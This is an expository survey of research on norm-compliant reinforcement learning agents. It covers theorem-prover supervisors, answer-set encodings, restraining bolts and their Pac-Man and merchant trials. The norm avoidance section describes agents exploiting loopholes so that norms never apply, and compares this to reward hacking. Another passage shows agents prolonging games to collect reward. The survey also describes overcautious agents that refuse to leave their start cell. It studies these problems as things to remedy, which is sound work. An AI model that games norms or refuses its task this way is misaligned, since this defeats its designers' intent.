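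This makes it easy to switch off a norm by accident. Suppose a designer adds a duty to eat orange ghosts when they are near and forgets to rank it against the vegan rule. Close to an orange ghost, where the ban on eating it is needed, the prover can no longer derive that ban, so the bans on moving towards the ghost also disappear. Ranking the new rule higher makes eating nearby orange ghosts a duty, and ranking it lower keeps the ban. Neufeld's "hungry vegetarian" norm base ranks it higher.

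Neufeld's dissertation opens with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which two laws of equal force leave a robot circling a selenium deposit, unable to approach it or leave. A robot under a normative supervisor would avoid this deadlock by doing whatever its training had made most rewarding.

The papers give different accounts of theories that contradict themselves. Neufeld and colleagues write in 2022 that if the prover derives both a duty and a ban for the same action, the theory is inconsistent and contains an unresolved conflict. They say SPINdle would then return neither conclusion, and the supervisor would treat the incomplete result as an empty compliant set. That would start the lesser-evil ranking and leave a record. But the example shows that when neither of two conflicting norms is ranked above the other, both proofs fail, and the prover reports each failure as a definite negative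 conclusion. The result is complete, so the supervisor has no reason to return an empty set.

A result can be incomplete when duties depend on each other in a circle. This happens with the robot that has to give way if the designer derives both a duty to go left and a duty to wait, since each duty bans the other action. Neufeld says that the prover then derives everything and the theory is no longer consistent. By the dissertation's definition, however, the theory is still consistent, because its facts do not clash and its superiority relation has no cycle. A consistent theory cannot prove both a duty and a ban for the same action.

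The proof condition gives a different result. To prove the duty to go left, the prover must first show that there is no duty to wait, which requires having already proved the duty to go left. It can therefore neither prove nor refute either duty. The general procedure from 2022 would detect the missing conclusions and return an empty set. The simplified procedure in the dissertation checks only for proven bans. There are none, so it would allow the robot to go right, which does not give way at all.

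None of the eight norm bases in the 2022 article contains an unresolved conflict, so the trials do not show how the program handles one. A supervisor could guard against both problems by recording every state in which two opposing rules apply and neither outranks the other.

### Counting broken rules

The superiority relation works only between rules with opposite conclusions, so it cannot settle a conflict between a ban on going left and a ban on going right when the agent has to go one way or the other. Neufeld leaves such cases to the lesser-evil ranking and gives the more important norm extra weight by stating it twice.

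In a trial called "unfair vegan", adding a second ban on eating the blue ghost reduced how often Pac-Man ate it. In 1,000 games with the hungry policy, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 and 20 under the plain vegan rule. The drop from 23 to 2 is about four standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Both times Pac-Man ate the blue ghost, he was in a dead end with the ghost at the exit, where every action risked eating it. He still won about 90 per cent of games.

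The trial had only two kinds of violation, and Pac-Man could usually choose between them. Counting violations becomes less reliable with more norms. Suppose a hospital robot cannot brake in time and has to swerve. Going left would hit a visitor, and going right would take it across a wet floor into a quiet corridor. Separate norms forbid hitting visitors, crossing wet floors and entering quiet corridors, so the translator derives one ban on Left and two on Right.

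| Assumed duty | Norms applied | Bans on moves applied | Defeated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(Left) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| O(Right) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The supervisor returns only Left, and the robot hits the visitor. If the designer includes two copies of the visitor norm and of the ban derived from it, the scores tie and the Q-values decide. Three copies protect the visitor, but the scores tie again if somebody later adds a third minor norm that going right would break. To make one norm outweigh all the minor ones, the designer has to know the largest number of minor norms an action could break at once.

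A better solution is to write exceptions as defeaters that permit the robot to use the wet floor and the quiet corridor when it would otherwise hit someone. With these exceptions, going right complies with the norms, so the supervisor does not need the ranking. But the designer can write them only for foreseen situations, and the ranking is meant for the others.

Splitting a norm also changes the result, because a norm counts for more when it is written out in more detail. Suppose that going left takes the robot over the wet floor and going right takes it into the quiet corridor, so that each action breaks one norm and the scores are equal. Someone then replaces the corridor norm with two, a ban on driving there and a ban on making noise there. The robot always makes noise when it drives, so the two bans rule out exactly what the old norm did, but the supervisor now sends the robot over the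 wet floor because going right breaks two norms.

The method that tests each action in turn is less sensitive to this, because it counts unfulfilled duties instead of rules. If two rules impose the same duty, breaking it counts once. But driving and making noise are two different duties, so the change would affect this method too.

Another weakness of the first method is that its score adds a point for every applied rule, including constitutive norms. Suppose the norm base contains a rule by which a duty to go left counts as patrolling the left wing, and no norm mentions patrolling. Assuming O(Left) still applies the rule and raises the score by one. Breaking a norm lowers the score by two, so two such rules would cancel out one violation. This does no harm in Pac-Man, since the rules for the different moves have the same form. In a larger norm base, the score could depend on how many terms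 someone had defined for each action.

Alcaraz's advisors weigh arguments on behalf of different stakeholders, and Hatschka and colleagues give each norm an explicit penalty, so neither design relies on a plain count.

### Weighted norms and deontic paradoxes

In Hatschka and colleagues' programs, each weak constraint has a level and a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. The solver compares *answer sets*, the sets of conclusions that satisfy a program's rules. It first minimises the total penalty at the highest level, then uses lower levels only to break ties.

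All their programs share a core. For each action, the solver guesses whether the action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden, and whether the agent performs it. Strict rules exclude any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or performs a forbidden one. Each obligation or prohibition adds a penalty of one at level 1, so the solver does not include unnecessary ones. A norm that makes an action obligatory is a weak constraint at a higher level, which penalises answer sets that lack the obligation.

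In defeasible deontic logic, a duty stays in force when the agent breaks it, and the violation is the combination of the duty and the contrary fact. In the answer-set version, a duty that the agent cannot fulfil drops out of the answer set and leaves only a penalty. A contrary-to-duty obligation therefore depends on what the agent does. If the agent does not perform the first duty, an answer set without the second duty incurs a penalty.

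Hatschka and colleagues used *deontic paradoxes* as test cases, which are small sets of norms for which standard deontic logic gives conclusions that most people reject. They sorted the paradoxes into three groups and worked through one from each.

- **Ross's paradox**, about the duty to post a letter. The program has two answer sets, and neither contains a duty to burn the letter. They differ only in whether the agent burns it anyway, and a rule that nobody can both post and burn a letter removes that option.
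- **Plato's dilemma**, in which someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and must also help their child in an emergency. The duty to help is at level 3 and the dinner at level 2, so the only answer set contains the duty to help.
- **The fence scenario**, in which a cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have one. For a cottage by the sea with a fence, neither of the two answer sets requires the fence to be white.

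The programmer has to set the levels, because the solver does not derive the judgement that a child in an emergency matters more than a dinner. The same is true of the superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic. The test cases show that the encoding can express the programmer's judgement without side effects such as a duty to burn the letter.

The fence scenario is the most useful of the three, because it combines an exception with a contrary-to-duty obligation. One might try to treat the white fence as another exception, by permitting a fence if it is white. That loses part of the meaning, since a white fence is better than a brown one but the owner should still not have it. An obvious translation into defeasible deontic logic has a different problem:

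⇒O ¬fence  
fence ⇒O white  
sea ⇝O fence

For a cottage by the sea, the defeater cancels the ban on the fence, but the second rule still applies and requires the fence to be white. The passive vegan rule has the same flaw. If another norm permitted Pac-Man to eat orange ghosts, the method that tests each action in turn would still count eating one on the move as a violation. Hatschka and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the seaside exception to both norms. A designer can do the same in defeasible deontic logic with a second defeater, sea ⇝O ¬white.

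Weights and levels also resolve the hospital robot case. If the norm about visitors is at level 3 and the minor norms are at level 2, no number of minor violations can outweigh hitting someone. If the designer wants several minor duties together to equal a major one, the designer can put them all at the same level with suitable weights. In the paper's example, three duties each have weight k and the major one has weight 3k. Splitting a norm still changes the balance within a level unless someone also divides its weight, but it cannot make the norm outweigh one at a higher level.

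Another problem with levels is that they rank norms nobody has compared. In Hatschka and colleagues' procedure, norms that take priority over no other norm receive level 2, the norms directly above them level 3, and so on. If a designer says only that norm A outranks norm B, and compares neither with norm C, then B and C are at level 2 and A is at level 3, so A also outranks C. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all obligations comparable and that some sets of norms may need solutions that are not comparable.

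In the vegan and vegetarian trials already described, Hatschka and colleagues' filter performed about as well as the one based on defeasible logic. They also tried a more complicated norm base, "weak vegan", which combines several features that Neufeld and colleagues tested separately. Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The first norm is at level 3 and the others are at level 2, and a persistent fact records that he has eaten his first ghost.

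Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man won 89.9 per cent, scored 1204 on average, and ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. The preference for sparing the blue ghost worked as well as it did in the unfair vegan trial, where he also ate 2, although the two trials expressed the priority in quite different ways.

The trial provides less evidence about the duty to stop, because the results do not include how often Pac-Man obeyed it. Hatschka and colleagues attribute the lower score in their vegan trial, 1204 against 1217, to the time he lost by stopping. But he ate only 45 ghosts, and each move lowers the score by one point, so obeying the duty every time would have lowered it by about 0.05 points per game. The agent also won 13 fewer games out of 1,000, which accounts for the whole difference because a loss scores at least 1,000 points less than a win. A change of that size is within the range of chance.

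Hatschka and colleagues list two limitations that the supervisor shares. The first is that even a simple norm can need many constraints. Their program replaces the ban on eating scared ghosts with bans on moving towards them, much as the supervisor's translator derives bans on moves. The second is that duties to maintain a condition are hard to encode. In their example, an agent must keep a child dry. Not pouring water on the child is not enough, because the agent may have to keep the child indoors if rain is coming, which requires looking further ahead than its next action.

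## Training trials that use the reasoner's verdicts

A filter that checks one move at a time cannot change the route a policy has learned. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* illustrates this with a car whose planned route includes a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor makes the car turn back at the entrance, although taking another route from the start would have been faster. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, describes a harder case. If a one-way street leads to the private road, the car has to either enter the private road or reverse illegally, even though every move that brought it there complied with the norms. An agent that encounters the norms during training can learn that the one-way street is a bad choice.

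### Norm-guided learning

In norm-guided learning, the supervisor forbids nothing. It judges each action the agent takes during training and passes on the verdict as a second reward, which the agent keeps apart from the points of the game:

R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives a ban on a in state s, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns a separate Q-value from each reward. It updates the Q-value for the norms, Q_N, with the usual rule, using R_N in place of the game's reward.

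Q_N estimates how many violations an action will lead to, with later ones counting for less. If γ is 0.9, an action that immediately violates a norm and leads to no other violations has the value −1, while one that complies but makes a violation unavoidable two steps later has the value −0.81. When a scared ghost can follow Pac-Man into a dead end, the supervisor permits entering it, but an agent that has been trapped there a few times will have learned a negative Q_N for that action.

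Neufeld tried two ways of choosing an action from the two Q-values. *Lexicographic selection* keeps only the actions with the highest Q_N, then takes the one with the highest ordinary Q-value. *Linear scalarisation* multiplies Q_N by a weight w, adds it to the ordinary Q-value, and takes the action with the highest sum.

For the delivery robot that may not enter the wet cell B, going right from A has a Q_N of −1 and waiting has a Q_N of 0. Under lexicographic selection, the robot therefore stays in A, however large the reward for the delivery. With the weighted sum, it stays there only if w exceeds 17.1. A penalty in the ordinary reward would have to exceed the same figure.

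Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not change which policies do best on punishments. If the supervisor gives −50 instead of −1, every expected total of punishments becomes 50 times as large, so the same policies remain best. The size therefore doesn't matter for lexicographic selection, which compares values of Q_N only with each other. A weighted sum combines them with the points of the game, so the weight has to suit the punishment. With a punishment of −50, the robot needs a weight of just over 0.34 instead of 17.1. To find a sufficient weight, Neufeld relies on an algorithm by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which works if at least one policy breaks no norms.

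### Pac-Man trained with the norms

These learners store a value for every state, so Neufeld first tested them on a smaller game with a grid of 5 by 3 cells, 11 food pellets, one ghost and one power pellet. Pac-Man's only duty is to be benevolent, which in practice forbids him from eating the ghost. The agents trained on 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games, with and without the supervisor filtering their moves. Neufeld then repeated the trial in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agents estimated both Q-values from features and trained on 300 games.

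| Maze | Training | Supervisor in test games | Won | Score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Small | Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Small | Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small | Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| Larger | Ordinary | No | 90.8% | 1546 | 1,669 |
| Larger | Norm-guided | No | 91.9% | 1228 | 34 |
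| Larger | Ordinary | Yes | 91.1% | 1216 | 43 |
| Larger | Norm-guided | Yes | 90.4% | 1204 | 21 |

In the small maze, the two selection rules gave identical figures, which Neufeld takes to mean that the agents had learned the same policy. The table therefore shows them as one result.

Training with the norms cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth, but the agent still ate 142. It could have avoided nearly all of them, since the same agent ate only one ghost when the supervisor filtered its moves, and that was the familiar accident in which the ghost becomes scared just as Pac-Man runs into it. The learned values must often have been wrong. This is not surprising, because Pac-Man, the ghost and the food pellets can form up to 15 × 15 × 2,048 arrangements, or about 460,000, and 9,000 games probably visit many of them rarely or never.

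Under supervision, the ordinary agent ate no ghosts but won fewer than half its games, because it had learned to hunt ghosts and the filter kept stopping it.

Neufeld concludes that norm-guided learning did better than supervising an ordinary agent in the larger maze. But the gap between norm-guided learning's 34 ghosts and the supervised agent's 43 is about one standard deviation, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence is stronger for combining both methods, which resulted in 21 ghosts, more than two and a half standard deviations below the supervised agent's 43.

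The larger maze has results only for the weighted sum. Under lexicographic selection, Pac-Man stayed in his starting cell, where he ran no risk of eating a ghost.

Neufeld also changed the norms so that Pac-Man could eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The supervised ordinary agent adapted without further training and ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. The norm-guided agent still avoided both after being retrained with the new permission. Its only feature describing ghosts was the number nearby, so it could not learn that it was allowed to eat one colour.

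With a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones, and won 94.4 per cent of its games, compared with 89.1 per cent for the supervised agent. But someone had to notice that the norms now depended on colour and redesign the features. Neufeld warns that such manual work could become unfeasible in complex environments.

### Counting the norms an action breaks

A fixed punishment is the same for every violation, so it is useless when every action breaks a norm. Neufeld showed this in 2024 with the merchant who must stay out of dangerous areas and must negotiate with bandits if they attack him in one. After norm-guided training, he took the right route, entering the dangerous area he could not avoid and going round the other, but he fought when the bandits attacked. Fighting and handing over his goods both brought a punishment of −1, because he was in a forbidden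 place either way, but fighting let him keep the goods.

The remedy, *violation counting*, stores one more number for each state and action, which is how many norms the action breaks there. The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Among these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest ordinary Q-value.

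When the bandits attack, fighting breaks two norms and unloading the goods breaks one, so the merchant unloads. Counting the violations requires no extra run of the theorem prover, because its conclusions already contain the count.

Neufeld also replaced the violation test with the method that checks each action in turn, so the agent can learn duties it can fulfil in more than one way.

Norm-guided learning with violation counting therefore covers contrary-to-duty obligations and situations with no compliant action. It does not cover deadlines. It also cannot represent cases where the agent's task is important enough to justify a violation, which Neufeld lists as future work.

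In a further experiment on foresight, Neufeld gave the merchant a map with four dangerous areas. The merchant cannot avoid the first. If he then enters the second, he meets no more danger, but if he goes around it, he has to cross the other two. The trained merchant entered the second area voluntarily and finished with two violations instead of three.

The agent's decision to make such a trade depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and entering each area adds one violating step. Entering the second area now counts as 1. If the two later areas are 5 and 8 steps away, they count as 0.59 + 0.43 = 1.02, so the merchant enters now. If they are 7 and 10 steps away, they count as 0.83, so the merchant complies now and breaks the norm twice later. A judge might not accept either calculation, since the law does not usually excuse an offence because it saved the offender from committing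 two others.

Neufeld proves that the three-step rule minimises the expected discounted number of steps at which the agent breaks at least one norm. Breaking five norms in one step counts the same as breaking one.

As a result, the agent can ignore how many norms a step breaks. Suppose a road forks and each branch contains one unavoidable violating step at the same distance, but the step on the left breaks one norm and the step on the right breaks five. At the fork, Q_N is the same for both branches and neither turn itself breaks a norm, so the agent takes whichever branch yields more reward. Punishing the agent for each broken norm would fix this example, but Neufeld is wary of graded punishments because their effects are hard to predict in complex norm systems.

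### Restraining bolts

The supervisor checks each state separately, so it cannot enforce a norm such as "reach the market before sunset", but a *restraining bolt* can. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, named the method after a science-fiction device that keeps droids obedient. In their setup, an authority observes different features of the world from the agent. The authority writes its requirements as temporal-logic formulas about finite sequences of events and attaches a reward to each.

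Such a formula translates into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a few states that reads the facts at each time step and changes state accordingly. The learner includes the automaton's state in its own state, so its Q-values can depend on past events.

In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted the method to norms in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. They found that rewarding compliance can backfire, because an agent also complies with a conditional norm when its condition does not hold. The agent then collects the reward for doing nothing and has a reason to prolong the game.

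In one example, a merchant earns 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item he unloads at the market. A norm forbids him to extract wood, and he receives r points for every step at which he does not break it. He can obey and deliver only ore, extract wood anyway, or stay with the bandits for 15 steps, failing to escape each time and collecting r points per step. With γ = 0.9, obeying beats extracting wood only if r is above 103.1 and beats staying with the bandits only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r makes obeying the best option.

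Neufeld and colleagues therefore replaced rewards with penalties. A *normative restraining bolt* has a formula for each way of breaking a norm and subtracts points when that formula comes true. In the example, the penalty must still exceed 103.1 to protect the trees, but any larger penalty works because the merchant no longer gains reward by staying with the bandits.

For the deadline, the formula is

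eventually(home ∧ (¬market until sundown))

and its automaton starts in an idle state. When the merchant is at home, it moves to a waiting state. If he reaches the market, it becomes idle again. If the sun goes down first, it registers a violation, the merchant loses 50 points, and the automaton returns to its idle state.

This return matters because an "eventually" formula, once true, stays true. Without it, a merchant who had entered one dangerous area could enter the next one without a further penalty. For duties to maintain a condition, the automaton goes back to its previous state instead, so the agent loses points for as long as the violation lasts.

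The researchers trained the merchant on 5,000 games under each of three norm bases.

| Norm base | Event the automaton looks for | Points | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | Being in a dangerous area | −5 | He avoids the dangerous area that he can avoid |
| Pacifist | Being attacked there and not unloading | −120 | He unloads when bandits attack |
| Environmentally friendly | Extracting wood | −100 | He extracts wood only once |
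| Environmentally friendly | Extracting wood while carrying none | +100 | The permission cancels the penalty for the first tree |
| Early | Sunset before he reaches the market | −50 | He takes a shorter, less profitable route |

The automata handle the contrary-to-duty obligation that a single temporal formula could not, because each norm has its own penalty. The merchant receives one penalty for being in a dangerous area and another if he does not unload.

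The method needs no theorem prover, since a table can store each automaton's transitions. But it automates less of the reasoning, because a person has to write a formula for each norm and work out how the exceptions interact. The permission to cut the first tree works only because its 100 points exactly match the penalty. Fewer points would leave a penalty on a permitted act, and more would give the merchant a net gain for using his permission.

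Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error. The penalties reflect how much it takes to outweigh the merchant's rewards, so they are a poor guide to how important the norms are. The penalty for violating the secondary duty is 24 times the penalty for violating the primary one, and someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that being in a dangerous area hardly matters.

The three researchers addressed this in their 2025 paper, which AIhub introduced with the ten-metre rule for cars. They treat every norm as a separate objective with its own Q-value, which estimates how often the agent will break that norm. The agent multiplies each of these values by a weight and adds the results to its ordinary Q-value. An algorithm calculates the weights from a ranking of the norms, so that the agent breaks the higher-ranked norms as rarely as possible.

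A policy that does as well as possible on every norm at once provably minimises the discounted number of violations of each. Such a policy exists if, in every state, at least one action is best for all the norms. If the norms conflict, the higher-ranked norm takes priority. In a test that AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. He crossed one dangerous area because he could not otherwise leave the start, then avoided the next one although crossing it would have earned him more.

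With separate Q-values, a norm can also be switched off after training by setting its weight to 0, and switched on again later. This weakens the main objection to putting norms into the reward, but only for norms that the agent learned during training, because a new norm needs its own Q-value. The agent may also have rarely explored the options that a norm made unattractive, so its estimates for them may be poor when the norm lapses.

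### Stakeholders who argue about the norms

The supervisor and the restraining bolt both require someone to decide beforehand when each norm applies. In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, advisors who represent different stakeholders argue about this.

One of Alcaraz's norms forbids a self-driving taxi to speed. Suppose the passenger's advisor objects that the passenger needs a hospital, and the advisor for law enforcement replies that the taxi is passing a school. The system builds a graph of which arguments attack which others. An argument stands unless a standing argument attacks it. Nothing attacks the school argument, so it stands and defeats the hospital argument, and the ban on speeding applies. If the taxi is not near a school, law enforcement's advisor cannot make that reply, so the hospital argument stands and the ban does not apply.

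A component called the judge turns the outcome into a number, and the agent learns from that number as in norm-guided learning. Alcaraz combined three earlier systems and explains what each lacked. Jiminy, which supplies the arguments, approves actions before the agent takes them and ignores their later consequences. AJAR, which turns judgements into rewards, lets an agent trade moral behaviour against success at its task, which Alcaraz considers unsuitable for norms. Norm-guided learning needs an expert to fix the norms and thresholds in advance.

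The taxi can choose its actions in two ways. Strict lexicographic selection always puts the norms first, however small the difference in Q_N. The tolerant version, which Alcaraz calls δ-lexicographic, allows a margin δ. Alcaraz trained agents with both rules in several taxi environments and tracked their rewards and violations during training.

A margin is useful when Q-values are estimates. Suppose waiting has a Q_N of −0.01 and driving on has −0.02. A strict agent waits, and if the values stay like this, it never delivers the passenger. If values within 0.05 of the best count as equal, the taxi chooses by its ordinary Q-values and drives on. But the margin applies at every step, so small risks can add up over a long journey.

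Pac-Man's refusal to leave his starting cell is an extreme case of a general problem that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) describe in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. When some risk of breaking a high-priority norm is inevitable, a strict agent may ignore the lower-ranked norms and its own task to reduce that risk slightly. Neufeld et al. let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one, and search for penalties that produce a policy with this trade-off.

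### Norm avoidance

An agent that learns from violations also learns when an act is not a violation. Alcaraz found that such an agent may arrange for a norm not to apply, and called this *norm avoidance*.

The environmentally friendly merchant may extract wood only if he is carrying none. If he could drop his wood without losing points, he could cut a tree, drop the wood, and cut the next, collecting 50 points each time. He could fell every tree on the map this way and never violate the norm. In the game used for the restraining bolts, he loses points for unloading anywhere except at the market, which makes this strategy less attractive, but no norm forbids it.

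Alcaraz compares norm avoidance to reward hacking, in which a learner collects rewards in a way its designer did not intend. Alcaraz rejects the reply that designers should write their norms more carefully, because conceptual flaws such as integer overflow and biased data have escaped notice many times in the history of computing.

It is hard to say exactly what is wrong with norm avoidance. A police officer who obtains a court order before collecting data also creates an exception to a ban, but this is the exception's intended use. A vegan Pac-Man who never eats a power pellet never has scared ghosts that he must avoid eating, which is prudent. The learner cannot distinguish these two cases from norm avoidance, because Q_N is 0 in all three. A remedy therefore needs information that the verdict on a single action does not contain, such as who brought about the exception and whether the agent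 had another reason to do so. Alcaraz acknowledges the danger of blocking acceptable behaviour along with norm avoidance.

Alcaraz proposes several remedies for reinforcement learners and describes them as a first step. The tests use small decision problems that vary three conditions:

- whether the agent or something outside it defeats the norm,
- whether the agent could reach its goal by a fully compliant path,
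- whether the agent has a second goal that takes it through a state where the norm lapses anyway.

The last condition matters because an agent may deactivate a norm as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A remedy that penalized every deactivation would penalize agents that were not trying to avoid the norm.

Run-time filtering cannot detect norm avoidance either, since every step complies. But training without the norms gives a policy no incentive to look for exceptions. For example, a merchant that has never lost points for cutting wood gains nothing by dropping it first. An agent trained with the norms can use the same foresight to avoid violations and to find loopholes.

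### Training, filtering, or both

The trials support the claim that training gives an agent foresight. The merchant chose a whole route with the norms in mind, which a filter that judges single moves could not have made him do. When both agents were supervised in the small Pac-Man maze, the norm-guided agent won 86.3 per cent of its games and the ordinary agent won 46.6 per cent. The ordinary agent had the same difficulty as the cautious Pac-Man that stopped in front of a forbidden power pellet.

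The trade-off is that the supervisor no longer checks every action. This loss is clearest in the small maze, where the agent ate 142 ghosts and the supervisor would have prevented nearly all of these violations. A shield would also check every action and look ahead, but it needs a model of the environment.

Finding the cause of a fault also becomes harder. Neufeld points out that if a trained agent does something objectionable that the norms allow, someone has to correct the norms and train it again. If the norms did forbid the act, it is unclear why the agent learned to do it, because the only information its Q-values keep about the norms is how likely violations are. As a partial remedy, Neufeld suggests using the stored violation counts to trigger the supervisor whenever the agent chooses an action that breaks a norm. The supervisor can then write a report that explains the violation but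 does not prevent it.

Neufeld recommends training the agent with the norms and then filtering its moves, a combination that had the fewest violations in the larger maze. It fits best when the norms rarely change. If someone adds a ban, the filter enforces it at once, but the policy still plans as if the ban did not exist. If someone lifts a ban, the filter allows the act, but an agent that has learned to avoid it may keep avoiding it until it is retrained. An agent trained without norms would use the new permission immediately, as the supervised Pac-Man did with the blue ghost.

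The two methods can also work against each other. On the map with four dangerous areas, the trained merchant enters the second one to avoid two others. A filter would block this because a compliant move is available, so he would go around that area, cross the next two, and commit three violations instead of two. A designer who combines the methods has to decide whether the agent may break a norm now to prevent more violations later. If it may, the filter needs an exception for planned violations and no longer guarantees that the agent complies whenever it can.

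## Computing cost and evidence beyond gridworlds

Training an agent with the norms and then filtering its moves requires running the theorem prover at every step of both phases. Neufeld and colleagues report that the prover, SPINdle, took 1.1 ms on average to generate its conclusions in the vegan Pac-Man games, and 97 ms at most. The theories rarely contained more than 50 rules. When no action was compliant, the lesser-evil ranking took 15 to 114 ms, with an average of 45.6 ms. The tests ran on a laptop with a four-core 1.6 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, which newer machines easily outperform.

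The two averages are hard to reconcile. The ranking runs the prover once for each possible action, and in nearly all the trapped states Pac-Man had three: two directions and Stop. Three runs of 1.1 ms would take about 3 ms, but the ranking took about 14 times as long, or 15 ms per run. Neufeld and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the ranking builds a new theory for each action and reads the prover's log of every rule. Another is that Java code runs slowly until it has been executed many times, and the supervisor seldom needed the ranking. A safer estimate is a range of 1 to 15 ms per run.

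### How the cost grows

The time for one run grows in proportion to the size of the theory, as the linear-time result implies. Adding actions increases the computation because each action needs its own rules, such as the rule that bans a move that counts as eating a ghost. Each action may also need its own run, and always does under the method that tests actions in turn. The agent repeats all of this computation at every decision.

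The table extends the Pac-Man figures to larger cases, assuming run time is proportional to the number of rules. The low end of each range is scaled from 1.1 ms for 50 rules, and the high end from 15 ms.

| Rules in the theory | Possible actions | One run | One run for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1.1–15 ms | 5.5–75 ms |
| 500 | 20 | 11–150 ms | 0.22–3 s |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.11–1.5 s | 11–150 s |

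If the supervisor had 5,000 rules, a car on a motorway, moving at about 30 metres per second, would travel between 3 and 45 metres during a single run, and at least 330 metres while the supervisor tested 100 actions one after another. The tests are independent, so several processors could share them, but the decision would still take as long as one run.

These estimates are probably too high for long theories, because part of the measured time must be fixed startup time for each run. The supervisor also writes out only the range rules that apply in the current state, and a designer could do the same with a long traffic code.

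The number of non-concurrence rules, which allow only one action at a time, however, grows quickly with the number of actions, because there is one rule for every ordered pair. Five actions need 20 rules and 100 actions need 9,900, nearly twice as many as the whole theory in the last row. The method that tests each action in turn can avoid most of them, because each run has only one action as a fact. For 100 actions, the translator could write 99 of them per run.

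An agent that must react within a fixed time also has to allow for the slowest query, which in the vegan games took 88 times as long as the average. Neufeld and colleagues call the overhead substantive but not prohibitive. They expect it to matter more with larger environments or norm bases, and say the approach will suit applications where transparency and oversight are more important than speed.

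### Computing the verdicts beforehand

Training makes the cost worse, because an agent may need thousands or even millions of practice games. But many of the calls to the prover are redundant. In Neufeld's general version of the supervisor, a verdict depends only on the norms, the labels of the state and the action. Two states with the same labels therefore always produce the same verdict. Neufeld uses this to replace the prover with a table, the *normative filter*, which a program builds once before training:

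1. List the state labels that the norms mention.
2. For each combination of present and absent labels, and for each action, build the theory with these as its facts.
3. Run SPINdle, count the obligations that the action leaves unfulfilled, and store the number.

The agent then looks up the number whenever it needs to check an action. An action with the number 0 complies, and if no action has a 0, the action with the lowest number is the lesser evil. The same table is used for run-time filtering, for the punishments in norm-guided learning and for counting violations.

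Neufeld tried this with the merchant and the bandits. The norms mention only two labels, being in danger and being attacked, so there are four combinations to test with each action. Building the table took 484 ms. Training for 500 games took 732.62 ms with the prover and 3.34 ms with the table. For 3,000 games, the times were 4,541.65 ms and 20.85 ms. The table cut training time by about 99.5 per cent throughout.

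The unit in these training times is doubtful. If 500 games took 3.34 ms, each game would take less than 7 millionths of a second, although the merchant has to cross the map and update its Q-values at every step. Seconds would be more plausible. The percentage is the same in either unit, but the unit affects how soon the time saved makes up for the time spent building the table. That would take about 330 games if the training times are in milliseconds, but less than one game if they are in seconds.

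Each additional label doubles the number of combinations, as in Neufeld's synthesis of temporal formulas. Persistent facts, such as whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, count as labels too. With ten actions and 1.1 ms per run, filling in the table would take about 11 seconds for a norm base that mentions 10 labels, more than 3 hours for 20 labels, and about 137 days for 30. Neufeld suggests leaving out combinations that no state has. A program could also fill in the table during training, storing each verdict the first time the agent needs it, so that it computes verdicts only for combinations that occur.

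The table's size also depends on how the designer describes the state. Pac-Man's supervisor receives positions, which would mean one label per cell for Pac-Man and for each ghost. With 220 cells, that is 660 labels, and no computer could list all their combinations. If ordinary program code first worked out whether each ghost is scared and which of the five actions would bring Pac-Man within its range, twelve labels would be enough. The table would then need 4,096 × 5 = 20,480 runs, or about 23 seconds at 1.1 ms each. But this would move the definition of "in range" from the norm base, where people can read and edit it, into the code.

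The table also makes the supervisor less flexible. It depends on every rule and priority, so changing any of them means rebuilding it, and the supervisor loses some of its advantage over shields. The loss is small for the merchant, because a new table takes half a second to build and he could use the old one in the meantime. With 20 labels, rebuilding would take hours, and he would follow outdated norms until it finished.

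The table also doesn't store reasons, so anyone who wants to know why an action has the number 2 must run the prover on that case.

### Obstacles outside the grid

Both methods of finding compliant actions start from a list of every action the agent could take. Pac-Man's list has at most five entries. A car's steering angle and acceleration vary continuously, and allowing only 100 values for each would still give 10,000 combinations. An agent that writes messages or computer commands has no such list.

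A designer could have the policy propose a few candidate actions and the supervisor test each as if the agent had taken it. This would keep the number of runs small, but an empty compliant set would then show only that none of the candidates complies. The lesser-evil ranking could return a violation even though the agent had a compliant action that its policy did not propose.

Perception is another difficulty, because the facts in a defeasible theory have no degrees of certainty. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, Neufeld's translator adds the fact that there is no pedestrian, and a norm that permits turning right when nobody is crossing will apply. The supervisor would record no violation. Lowering the threshold for detecting pedestrians reduces this risk but also makes the car stop for shadows. In the robot-arm trial described earlier, a safety margin for such uncertainty made a large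 difference, but the right size depends on the sensor and the task.

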